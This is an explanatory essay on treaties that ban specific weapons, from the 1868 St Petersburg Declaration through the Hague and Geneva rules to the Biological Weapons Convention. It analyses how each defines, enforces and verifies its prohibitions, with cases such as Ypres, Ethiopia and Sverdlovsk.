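# Treaties banning specific military technologies: how prohibited acts are defined, enforced and verified

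## The parts of a weapons ban

A weapons ban is a treaty in which states promise not to do certain things with a certain kind of weapon. The earliest formal one dates from 1868, when a group of mostly European powers met in St Petersburg and renounced small exploding projectiles. Later bans covered poison gas, germ weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter many smaller ones). Governments are now discussing autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator doing so, and there are also proposals for treaties against particular AI capabilities.

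Some treaties outlaw a weapon altogether, while others, as Zagel points out in *Researching the International Weapons Law*, limit only its production, stockpiling, use or trade. The arrangements for checking compliance also vary widely. But nearly all the treaties contain the same few parts, and knowing these parts helps in reading any of them.

The central part of a weapons ban is the prohibited act, which consists of a verb and an object. The verb may be "use", "develop", "produce", "stockpile" or "transfer". The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines prohibits all five and also forbids helping anyone else to do them. The object is the weapon, which must be defined by its material, its effect or the purpose of the person who holds it.

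A ban also specifies the circumstances in which it applies. The 1868 declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, so they could still use exploding bullets against a state that had not joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its parties "never in any circumstances" to commit the prohibited acts, so it applies in peace as well as war. Exceptions narrow the prohibited act further. They matter most for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A treaty on poisons or germs has to leave room for medicine and industry, usually through a general purpose criterion, a definition that forbids the material for every purpose except listed peaceful or protective ones.

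The remaining parts concern the states that accept the treaty, called "states parties". As a rule, the treaty binds only them. It may include a way to check whether they comply, and it usually has a clause on how a state can withdraw.

### One sentence, word by word

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) puts all its rules on weapons in protocols attached to the main treaty. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon, and states consent to each separately. The shortest, the *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments (Protocol I to the 1980 Convention)* (1980), has been in force since December 1983 and consists of one sentence. It forbids the use of any weapon whose "primary effect" is to "injure by fragments" that X-rays cannot detect "in the human body".

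Protocol I responds to a medical worry. A surgeon can find a steel splinter on an X-ray and remove it, but a glass splinter may not show, so the surgeon has to cut and search, which prolongs the harm to a soldier who has already left the fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, states in *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury* the general principle that armies may not use weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. Protocol I turns that principle into a test for one kind of weapon, without using the word "suffering".

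The sentence prohibits only "use", so taken alone it still allows a state party to design, build and store shells packed with glass, and to sell them to another state. UNOG's *Protocol on Non-Detectable Fragments*, a reference page for translators at the United Nations Office at Geneva, sets the English text beside the Spanish and French, whose verbs (*emplear*, *employer*) mean the same thing. The convention's closing article, reprinted in full in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1984), makes all six language versions equally authentic, so a wider verb in any of them would have given lawyers grounds to argue for a broader ban.

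"Any weapon" covers bullets, shells, bombs and mines, as well as weapons not yet invented. The words "primary effect" then narrow the ban sharply. A mine with a plastic case may drive bits of plastic into a leg, but the mine is outside the ban if it injures mainly by blast or metal. The protocol sets no figure for the share of injuries that makes an effect "primary", and it sets up no body to decide close cases. The word "effect" also makes the test depend on what the weapon does, whereas the test in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers depends on what the weapon's makers designed it to do.

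The protocol's phrase "injure by fragments" excludes blast, burns and poison, and "in the human body" excludes damage to vehicles or buildings. The X-ray clause also excludes ordinary steel fragments, which X-rays can detect, so the great majority of shells and grenades remain lawful. As Natalie Nunn notes in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the protocol bans one property of a fragment rather than fragmentation in general.

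A laboratory can run the X-ray test, but the test ties the rule to a single instrument. A splinter that X-rays would miss is forbidden even if ultrasound would find it, and a steel splinter is lawful even if the wounded soldier's field hospital has no X-ray machine to find it. The textbook chapter *The 1980 Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* sums the protocol up as a ban on glass bullets. This summary is convenient but narrower than the text, which mentions neither glass nor bullets and would also cover plastic or wooden fragments from a bomb.

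The sentence contains no exceptions and provides for no inspectors or penalties. By July 2024, 120 states had accepted it, compared with 127 for the convention as a whole, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons*.

Nunn calls the protocol "arms control at its cleanest" and credits its smooth record to a precise line drawn early. The record may also be smooth because armies had little use for the weapon. Greenwood notes in *The law of weaponry* that a 1973 United Nations survey still gave glass-filled projectiles as an example of an unlawful weapon, and remarks that these were hardly standard weapons. No army is known to have fielded them widely, and they offer no particular military advantage. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that precise wording can restrain an army that wants the weapon.

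### Using a weapon and having one

Protocol I belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how the sides in an armed conflict may fight. IHL "only applies in an armed conflict", according to the UK Government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level*. A ban on use would mostly be limited to armed conflict anyway, because the act it forbids is firing the weapon at an enemy, and there is no enemy in peacetime.

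"Armed conflict" can be defined broadly or narrowly. The CCW at first applied to wars between states. Boothby, in *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, asks why people in a civil war should face injuries that states have banned in wars with each other. In 2001 the parties extended the convention to civil wars, but the change binds only states that ratify it.

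A ban on possession is a disarmament rule. It has to apply in peacetime, because states could otherwise build up their arsenals before a war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas in war, so a party could still produce and store thousands of gas shells. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans production and storage, and it created an inspectorate.

| Treaty | Forbidden verbs | When it applies | Inspectors |
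|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | use | war between states | none |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain | war and peace | none |
| CCW Protocol I (1980) | use | armed conflict | none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, use | war and peace | yes |

Lawyers differ in how they label this split. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts bans on production and stockpiling as part of IHL. The U.S. Department of Defense, in a reply to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a purchasing directive that lists arms control agreements separately from the law of armed conflict. The verb in a ban is a better guide than the label because it determines when a state could violate the ban.

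Rules on use do affect what states do in peacetime in one way. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (a 1977 treaty unrelated to CCW Protocol I) obliges a state that studies, develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether IHL or other international law would forbid its use. The ICRC holds that this duty follows from the ban on illegal weapons itself, because a state that means to respect the ban has to check what it is acquiring. A defence ministry considering buying glass-filled shells would therefore have to ask whether it could lawfully fire them, and would find that it could not. The review is a real obstacle to buying the shells, but it does not ban owning them, and the state conducts it itself.

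The choice of verb also determines how hard verification is, meaning the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps to the treaty. Using a weapon tends to leave evidence that outsiders can examine, such as wounds, remnants and witnesses. A stockpile is harder for outsiders to examine because it is kept on the territory of the state with the most reason to hide it. To be trusted, treaties that ban possession therefore need further measures, namely declarations, in which a party reports its own stocks and sites, and on-site inspections. The table shows that states have not always provided these. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its parties to make or keep germ weapons but has no inspectors.

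### The state and the soldier

If an army fires glass-filled shells in a war between two parties to Protocol I, its state has broken a promise to other states. They can demand that it stop and make good the damage, and they can sue if a court has jurisdiction, but nobody goes to prison as a result. Before the International Criminal Court existed, the ICRC listed ways to enforce the 1980 convention. One option it considered was sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears cases between states, but it noted that this court cannot deal with individual accountability.

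A court can punish the officer who gave the order only if some law makes the conduct a crime for individuals. That law may be national penal legislation or the statute of an international court. A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which a court can punish an individual. Protocol I creates no crime of its own, so the officer's guilt depends on rules found elsewhere and on proof of what the officer personally did and knew.

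The crime can be narrower than the ban, so a state can be in breach without any soldier being guilty of a crime. A declaration of 1899 forbids its parties to use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, whatever the soldier knew or intended. Before the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must also show that the accused knew the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering. According to the American military's law-of-war manual, the crime covers only bullets calculated to cause superfluous injury and does not reflect any ban on expanding bullets as such. An article in Just Security endorses this reading.

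Companies and private individuals are in a similar position to soldiers. A weapons ban is an agreement among states, so it restricts an arms maker only when a state passes a law that binds the company.

### Getting in and getting out

Five terms cover most of what happens between a treaty's drafting and its abandonment.

- Signature announces that a state supports the text, and usually does not yet bind the state to carry it out.
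- Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding; a state that never signed can do the same by accession.
- A reservation is a statement, made on joining, by which a state excludes or alters a clause for itself, where the treaty allows this.
- Consensus means that a decision passes without a vote because no state objects.
- Withdrawal, or denunciation, is the notice by which a party ends its obligations, often after a waiting period.

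States that sign a treaty do not always ratify it. In July 2024 the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties and another 12 states that had signed but not ratified. Even ratification may achieve little if the treaty never enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot do so until 44 nuclear-capable states ratify it, and by 2023 some of them still had not. Zagel lists two nuclear arms agreements, SALT II (1979) and START II (1993), that Washington and Moscow signed but that never took effect.

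The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. Nunn argues that under this rule the convention limits progress as much as it enables it, because states can agree only on what the most reluctant government will tolerate. States that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines could not get one through the CCW, so they wrote a separate treaty in 1997. However, several governments, including the United States, agreed to attend the talks that led to the CCW only because nobody could outvote them, and a ban does not bind the main military powers if they have not joined it.

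States have used their right to withdraw from weapons treaties. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. In August 2019, the United States withdrew from the treaty that had eliminated its own and Moscow's intermediate-range missiles. In 2025, several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the mine treaty, according to the Lieber Institute article.

Customary law can bind a state that has left a weapons treaty or never joined it. This law arises from the consistent practice of states when they treat that practice as a legal duty. It supplies rules where a party to a conflict has not ratified a treaty, as the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) explains. The ICRC holds that the ban on non-detectable fragments is customary law, in a rule that its casebook entry *Non-detectable fragments* cites. On that view,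 the ban would still bind a state that denounced Protocol I.

The United States disputes part of the ICRC's list and has rejected its rule on exploding bullets. The list also covers the use of weapons. Its rules on chemical and biological weapons, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports them, forbid using those weapons but do not mention keeping them. A state that leaves a treaty banning possession may therefore still be bound not to use the weapon but be free, as far as these rules go, to build and store it.

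For each treaty from 1868 onwards, we need to find out exactly what it forbids, whom it binds, and how anyone would know if a party broke it.

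## Bans on use between armies, 1868–1925

### The 400-gram line

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, chiefly to blow up ammunition wagons. In 1867 it modified the bullet to explode on soft targets, such as the human body. The Russian government did not want to use this version or let another army take advantage of it, so it proposed a general ban, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

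In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, reprinted in the ICRC's treaty database, the states that met in St Petersburg renounced "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that is explosive or carries fulminating or inflammable substances. The weight limit separates rifle bullets from artillery shells. A rifle bullet of the 1860s weighed around thirty grams and usually hit one man, so an explosive charge only worsened the injury of someone the bullet had already stopped. A bursting shell could hit a whole group or wreck a gun, which gave armies a military reason for the charge. Anyone could apply the limit by weighing a projectile, without having to assess the suffering it caused.

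According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough to do that. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate" the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that aim and are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "uselessly". Under this reasoning, any amount of suffering is acceptable if it achieves a military result, and only the excess is wrong, so two governments can accept every step and still disagree about a particular weapon.

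*The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (2021) treats the St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gram weight limit as out of date, but its preamble as having lost none of its value. The limit used weight to distinguish projectiles meant for men from those meant for equipment. This stopped working after the arrival of the aeroplane. In both world wars, air forces fired explosive rounds far lighter than 400 grams at aircraft to hit their engines and fuel tanks.

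The agreement's humanitarian character is open to dispute. *'Explosive Missals'* (2014), an article based on the treaty terms and diplomatic correspondence, argues that Britain in 1868 wanted to avoid limits on advanced technology in its imperial wars. The declaration bound its parties only "in case of war among themselves", so it did not apply to those wars.

The declaration also had a clause that ended the ban during a war if an outside state joined in. Suppose that states A and B have both signed and go to war with each other. Neither may fire exploding bullets. If state C, which has not signed, then enters on A's side, the ban lapses for the whole war. A and B may then fire such bullets at each other, and B may also fire them at C. The clause spared B from facing a weapon that it could not use in return, but it also let any outsider, however small, cancel the ban for everyone in the war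 by entering it.

### Three declarations from The Hague

Russia called a larger conference at The Hague in 1899 and asked for much more, including a freeze on new types of rifle and field gun. The great powers refused nearly all of it. *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an account by a member of the conference, records that Russia was the only great power to vote for a ban on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted. The conference did agree on three declarations about particular weapons. Like the 1868 declaration, each would stop binding the parties in a war if a state that had not signed it joined the fighting.

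*Declaration (IV,1)* banned the parties from dropping explosives or firing projectiles from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature", wording broad enough to cover the aeroplane, which did not yet exist. A sub-committee had wanted a permanent ban, but Captain Crozier of the United States had the term cut to five years. He argued that attacks from balloons were objectionable because they were inaccurate and might hit people who took no part in the fighting, and that later inventions might make them more accurate.

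The 1899 ban on projectiles from balloons expired in September 1905. Aviation had advanced by the time the powers met again in 1907, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* reports that France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign or did not ratify the renewal. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. The ban's wording was broad enough to cover the new technology, but most of the states that expected to use that technology no longer wanted the ban.

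The declaration on bullets caused the sharpest quarrel, because the British army was already using the weapon. It prohibits bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Its examples, in the ICRC copy of the conference's Final Act, are bullets whose hard envelope leaves part of the core bare or has incisions in it. That describes the dum-dum, which Britain made at an arsenal near Calcutta. Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, accepted the St Petersburg principle and argued that the dum-dum satisfied it. He told the conference that the narrow, fully jacketed British bullet did not reliably stop a charging enemy, and that in one campaign in India a man hit five times had still walked a considerable distance to a British hospital. On this view, the extra damage had a use. He added that the frightful wounds reported from experiments at Tübingen came from a bullet of different construction.

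Crozier objected that if the text banned only two features of a bullet, designers would look for a third, such as a tendency to turn sideways on entering the body and tumble end over end. He proposed banning every bullet that inflicts uselessly cruel wounds, beyond what is needed to put a man out of action. Other delegates found this too vague. Their objection had force, because his wording would have left each government to judge its own bullets, and Britain had just judged the dum-dum acceptable. But the narrow text did leave tumbling bullets lawful. The committee kept the narrow text by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against.

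Before the final vote, the Dutch delegate Karnebeek privately tried to persuade Britain to accept the new rule. He pointed out that if it were attached to the St Petersburg text, it would apply only between parties, so Britain could keep using its bullet in colonial wars. Britain still refused, but it joined the declaration in 1907. Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, observes that many colonial powers later argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations. The argument was self-serving, but Karnebeek's offer shows that the limit was part of the original bargain.

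Gas provoked much less opposition. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* commits its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The word "sole" keeps ordinary explosive shells lawful, even though they also give off noxious fumes. It could also permit a shell that scatters both gas and metal, since spreading gas is not that shell's only object.

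The American naval delegate, Captain Mahan, cast the only vote against the 1899 ban on gas shells. He argued that nobody could know whether they would be crueller than existing weapons, because nobody had yet built a working one. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, he said. He also thought it illogical to object to gassing men when everyone accepted torpedoing a warship at midnight and leaving four or five hundred sailors to drown. His first point applies to any ban made before the weapon exists, but the lack of a working shell also made the ban easy to accept, because no army yet depended on gas shells.

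### Chlorine at Ypres

According to *Gas Warfare*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, French troops fired tear-gas rifle grenades from August 1914, early in the First World War, and German artillery fired irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle that October, both with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into trenches held by French, Algerian, British and Canadian troops, who had no protection against it.

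The argument that this was lawful is that the declaration prohibits only the use of certain projectiles. A cylinder opened in a trench is not a projectile, because nobody fires or throws it.

In May 1915 a member of parliament asked the British government about this gap. Tennant, the minister who replied, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said that the spreading of gas was "the object of the prohibition rather than the means" (Hansard, 1915). This is a sensible account of why states wanted the ban, but because the text they agreed on specified projectiles, a government that wanted to use gas could rely on that wording to justify releasing it by other means.

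The older rule against poison provided a stronger argument against the use of chlorine, because chlorine is poisonous and the rule applied whether it was delivered in a shell or on the wind. The armies of France and the Holy Roman Empire had agreed in 1675 to forbid poisoned bullets and to punish soldiers found with them. The American army's code of 1863 excluded poison "in any manner". Article 23(a) of the rules for land warfare, adopted in 1899 at the same conference as the gas declaration, forbids poison and poisoned weapons.

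Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, gives reason to doubt that the poison article already covered gas. The delegates of 1899 passed that article without any discussion but debated the gas declaration at length. By "poison" they meant natural substances and an old, disreputable practice, whereas "asphyxiating gases" were products of modern chemistry. If the poison article had covered gas, they would hardly have needed a separate declaration. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* instead describes the declaration as one application of the customary ban on poison. The poison article's wording favours this second reading, though Zanders's history makes it doubtful that the drafters intended it. Under either reading, Germany could defend its use of gas in public because the gas declaration named a delivery method.

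The loophole explains only how the gas war began. Britain copied the cylinder method at Loos in September 1915. Later in the war, most gas was fired in artillery and mortar rounds, as 1914-1918-online notes, and many of these clearly fell within the 1899 wording. By then each side was responding to the other's use of gas, and no outside body existed to stop them. Under the switch-off clause, the gas declaration ceased to bind any of the belligerents in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never signed it, entered the war. The four countries with dependable figures counted about 496,000 gas casualties, dead and wounded.

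### The Geneva Protocol

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, while the victors continued their own programmes. A committee on gas at the 1921–22 Washington naval conference concluded that nobody could limit production, because most of the toxic compounds had essential industrial uses. It proposed to make gas lawful against military targets. The United States blocked this and obtained a ban on use instead. But France refused to ratify the resulting treaty because of its rules on submarines, and it never took effect.

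A 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade took up the subject again. According to Zanders, the United States proposed a ban on exports of poison gas, but delegates could not separate chemicals for war from chemicals for industry because they were the same chemicals. Smaller states also objected that an export ban would leave them defenceless against countries with large chemical industries, which could make their own gas. The conference instead banned use in a separate one-page protocol. Poland, which feared germ warfare from Soviet Russia, had bacteriological methods added to the ban, and no delegate objected.

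The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) corrects the definition of 1899. It bans the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of any comparable liquid, material or device. It drops the earlier terms "projectiles" and "sole object", and now plainly covers releasing chlorine from a cylinder or spraying liquid mustard agent from an aircraft. The word "poisonous" also combines two prohibitions that the delegates of 1899 had kept separate. The Protocol's coverage of milder agents was less clear. The equally authentic French text has *similaires* ("similar") where the English has "other", and governments argued for decades about whether the ban extended to tear gas.

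The 1925 Geneva Protocol extended the ban to more weapons but still prohibited only their use, so production and storage stayed lawful. The parties also agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which left out colonial subjects, insurgents and states that had not joined. The Protocol did improve on the Hague rules in one respect. Under those rules, the ban lapsed when an outsider joined a war, but under the Protocol the parties on either side remain bound towards each other.

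Many governments then attached reservations that narrowed their obligations under the Protocol. Under the reservations that Zanders quotes, the state is bound only towards other parties, and it ceases to be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, fail to respect the Protocol. For a state with such a reservation, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. Zanders thinks that the contractual wording already gave a victim the right to retaliate, so the reservations mostly made an existing right explicit. Because they release the attacked state from the whole Protocol, their wording would allow it to respond to a gas attack with biological weapons.

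A promise not to use gas first fits with allowing stockpiles, because a state that intends to retaliate with gas has to keep some. The promise also depends on knowing who used gas first, and the Protocol did not appoint anyone to investigate.

### Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, and Italy had joined without a reservation. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard-gas bombs and later sprayed the liquid over soldiers, villagers and livestock. Ethiopia had no gas of its own, so it could not make the threat of retaliation on which the reservations relied.

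Italy at first denied the reports, then defended gas as a reprisal, citing the killing of captured airmen and Ethiopian use of expanding bullets. This defence was weak even under the reservations other states had made. Those reservations released a party only after its enemy had broken the Protocol itself, and Ethiopia had used neither gas nor germs.

The League of Nations, whose members had promised to resist aggression, had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but these left out oil, which the Italian campaign needed most. When Ethiopia complained about gas, the League's Council reminded both sides in April 1936 that the Geneva Protocol bound them, but added no penalty. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May. Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to the League's Assembly at the end of June, and in July its members lifted the sanctions.

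The Protocol gave the League nothing to enforce before the first attack. Italy could lawfully make mustard gas, ship it to East Africa and store it beside its airfields, and it violated the Protocol only when it used the gas.

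## Banning possession by purpose: biological weapons and environmental modification, 1972–2026

The Geneva Protocol let states produce and store biological weapons as long as they did not use them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) banned production and storage too. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and governments then agreed to treat biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more and took another two decades to renounce. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' reference page *Biological Weapons Convention*. *Armes biologiques* (La Nouvelle Tribune, April 2026) reported 189 parties.

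### Types, quantities and purposes

Article I, which the American non-profit NTI reprints, commits each party never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins unless both the type and the quantity are justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

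The words about types and quantities are the general purpose criterion. The treaty lists no germs and sets no limit in grams, so an assessor first asks what the holder wants the germs for. "Prophylactic" covers preventing disease, chiefly with vaccines. "Protective" covers defensive work such as testing gas masks and detectors, and "other peaceful purposes" includes diagnosis, teaching and industry. The assessor then asks whether that purpose requires both this kind of germ and this quantity. If it doesn't, the holding is unlawful.

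Suppose a laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine keeps ten vials of the bacterium in a freezer. To test whether vaccinated animals survive infection, it needs a strain that kills unvaccinated ones, so the type is justified, and ten vials are a plausible amount. If the same laboratory held 500 kilograms of dried spores, the type would still be justified, but the state would be in breach even if nobody had built a bomb, because no vaccine trial uses more than a tiny fraction of that quantity.

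The cases in between are harder. A vaccine factory can justify growing hundreds of litres of live culture at a time, but it would struggle to explain why it had dried the culture and milled it into particles small enough to reach the lungs. On the usual reading, even the ten vials become unlawful if the laboratory keeps them as seed stock for a weapon, although they would look the same in the freezer.

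This wording's great strength is that it does not go out of date. The gas declaration of 1899 named projectiles, and Germany released gas from cylinders instead. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already applies to viruses that nobody has yet made. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 the chairman of talks on the BWC drew delegates' attention to reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not seen in nature, which the treaty covers without amendment.

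The drawback is that guilt depends on purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. States that comply also have difficulty proving it. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused NATO countries of breaching the BWC through more than 300 medical laboratories around the world. He offered no documented proof, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, but the accused governments have no agreed procedure for clearing themselves.

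The ban on delivery equipment raises a similar difficulty, since a crop sprayer can spread pesticide or germs. Switzerland therefore reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. The United States objected, saying that the ban covers equipment whose design shows that it could have no use except the banned one, or that its makers intended it to be capable of that use. Few items would meet those criteria, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

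In 2001, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials called the work defensive. But the Biological Weapons Convention makes an exception for protective purposes only in its clause on agents, not in its clause on weapons, so several arms-control lawyers thought the project breached the treaty.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not explicitly forbid use. The drafters left that to the Geneva Protocol, which had many reservations. In 1996 the parties declared that using biological agents in any way inconsistent with peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I. This makes sense because no one can use a biological weapon without first possessing it.

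### Consultation and complaint

A party that suspects another of cheating has two options under the BWC. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, and a later agreement allows any of them to call a formal meeting to do so. Cuba called one in 1997, claiming that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects on the island. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to signal his position to another plane. The meeting could not establish which account was true. Russia called another in September 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, as CBW Events (2022) reports, and again the parties reached no common finding.

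Article VI allows a party to take a complaint, with supporting evidence, to the United Nations Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution to start one. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, the three governments that took charge of the treaty's paperwork in 1972, could therefore each block an inquiry into itself or an ally, while a smaller state with no ally among the permanent members had no way to block one.

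No party used Article VI for almost half a century. Russia was the first, in late 2022, when it asked the Council to set up a commission on the Ukrainian laboratories after its consultative meeting failed. China and Russia voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal got two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. The vote points to a second weakness in this route. Council members had to judge a technical accusation politically because the BWC provides no neutral body to examine the evidence first.

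### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union ratified the BWC in 1975 while expanding its biological weapons programme. In 1973–74 its leaders had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Some Biopreparat institutes did real medical work, which they could cite when asked about their purpose.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the whole programme's peak staff at about 60,000. He claimed that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days in wartime. These are a defector's figures, and specialists dispute some of his other claims. But Americans who later helped to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant found fermenters of 20,000 litres each.

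On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed infected meat that people had bought privately. Anthrax did occur among livestock in the region, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 and received the same explanation, but it did not go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

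In 1992 and 1993 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and American and Russian colleagues investigated in the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from an official list of the dead, gravestones, and interviews with families and survivors. They used these to map where the victims had been in the daytime in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military site. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport weather records showed a wind blowing along that line on 2 April.

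Two Russian pathologists had also kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Together, this evidence refuted the meat story, but it did not by itself prove a breach of Article I. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that a laboratory working only on vaccines might hold.

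Evidence of purpose came from people inside the system. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the deaths. That year his government acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued until 1992, and agreed with Britain and the United States on mutual visits to suspect sites. The visits gradually stopped within a few years. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders cannot confirm that the whole programme ended.

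For about seventeen years, one of the treaty's three sponsors ran the largest known biological weapons programme, and neither Article V nor Article VI stopped it. CBW Events still credits the convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. That is possible, though the weapons may also have spread less than feared partly because they had limited appeal to most armies.

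### The protocol of 1995–2001

Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual reports on facilities such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. Many parties send none, and nobody has a mandate to check the reports. After the Soviet revelations the parties wanted stronger measures. A group of government experts assessed 21, from satellite images to inspections, and concluded in 1993 that none would be enough alone but some combinations could help. From 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of all interested parties negotiated a legally binding protocol.

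One part of the talks, which BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) lists as "Definitions of Terms and Objective Criteria", directly concerned the general purpose criterion. Russia wanted lists of dangerous agents and threshold quantities. An inspector can check a threshold far more easily than a purpose. Western governments objected that a threshold would make any smaller amount look lawful, whatever its owner meant to do with it. Biology supports their objection, because bacteria multiply and a state could grow enough for a weapon from a permitted vial in days or weeks.

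The chairman's 2001 draft ran to about 200 pages. It would have required parties to declare their most relevant sites and created an organisation to visit randomly chosen ones, with the power to investigate suspected breaches. That July, the United States rejected the whole approach. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, since a state could hide a small programme at an undeclared site or clean a declared one before a visit. He also argued that visits would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defensive laboratories, and that the text would weaken export controls.

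Supporters replied that Washington was setting the wrong standard. They wanted visits to force a cheat to keep up a false story across declarations, records and staff interviews, at the risk that some detail would not fit. They had never expected visits to find every hidden programme. British trial inspections had also suggested that a site could show visitors enough without losing its commercial secrets. Supporters also pointed out that some of the weaknesses Washington complained of came from limits on visits that the United States itself had sought.

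Iraq offers a partial test of whether inspectors can identify a weapons programme. It had signed the BWC but did not ratify it until 1991, when the terms that ended the Gulf War required it to. UN inspectors, with far wider powers than the draft protocol proposed, then found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not explain the difference. In July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, and in August, after a senior official defected, it admitted putting them into weapons. This shows that quantities can expose a purpose, as Article I assumes. But the inspectors needed four years and powers imposed on a defeated country, which supports Mahley's doubts about what occasional visits could find. However, without the protocol nobody had a right to visit at all, which weakens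 his case against it.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal halted it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that several delegations had called for the work to go on, and that it could have continued without the consensus rule.

### The talks up to late 2026

In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures" (quoted in BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group covers seven topics, ranging from scientific advice to help for poorer countries, and it too needs consensus. In December 2025 it missed its target for a final report, having agreed on about half the text.

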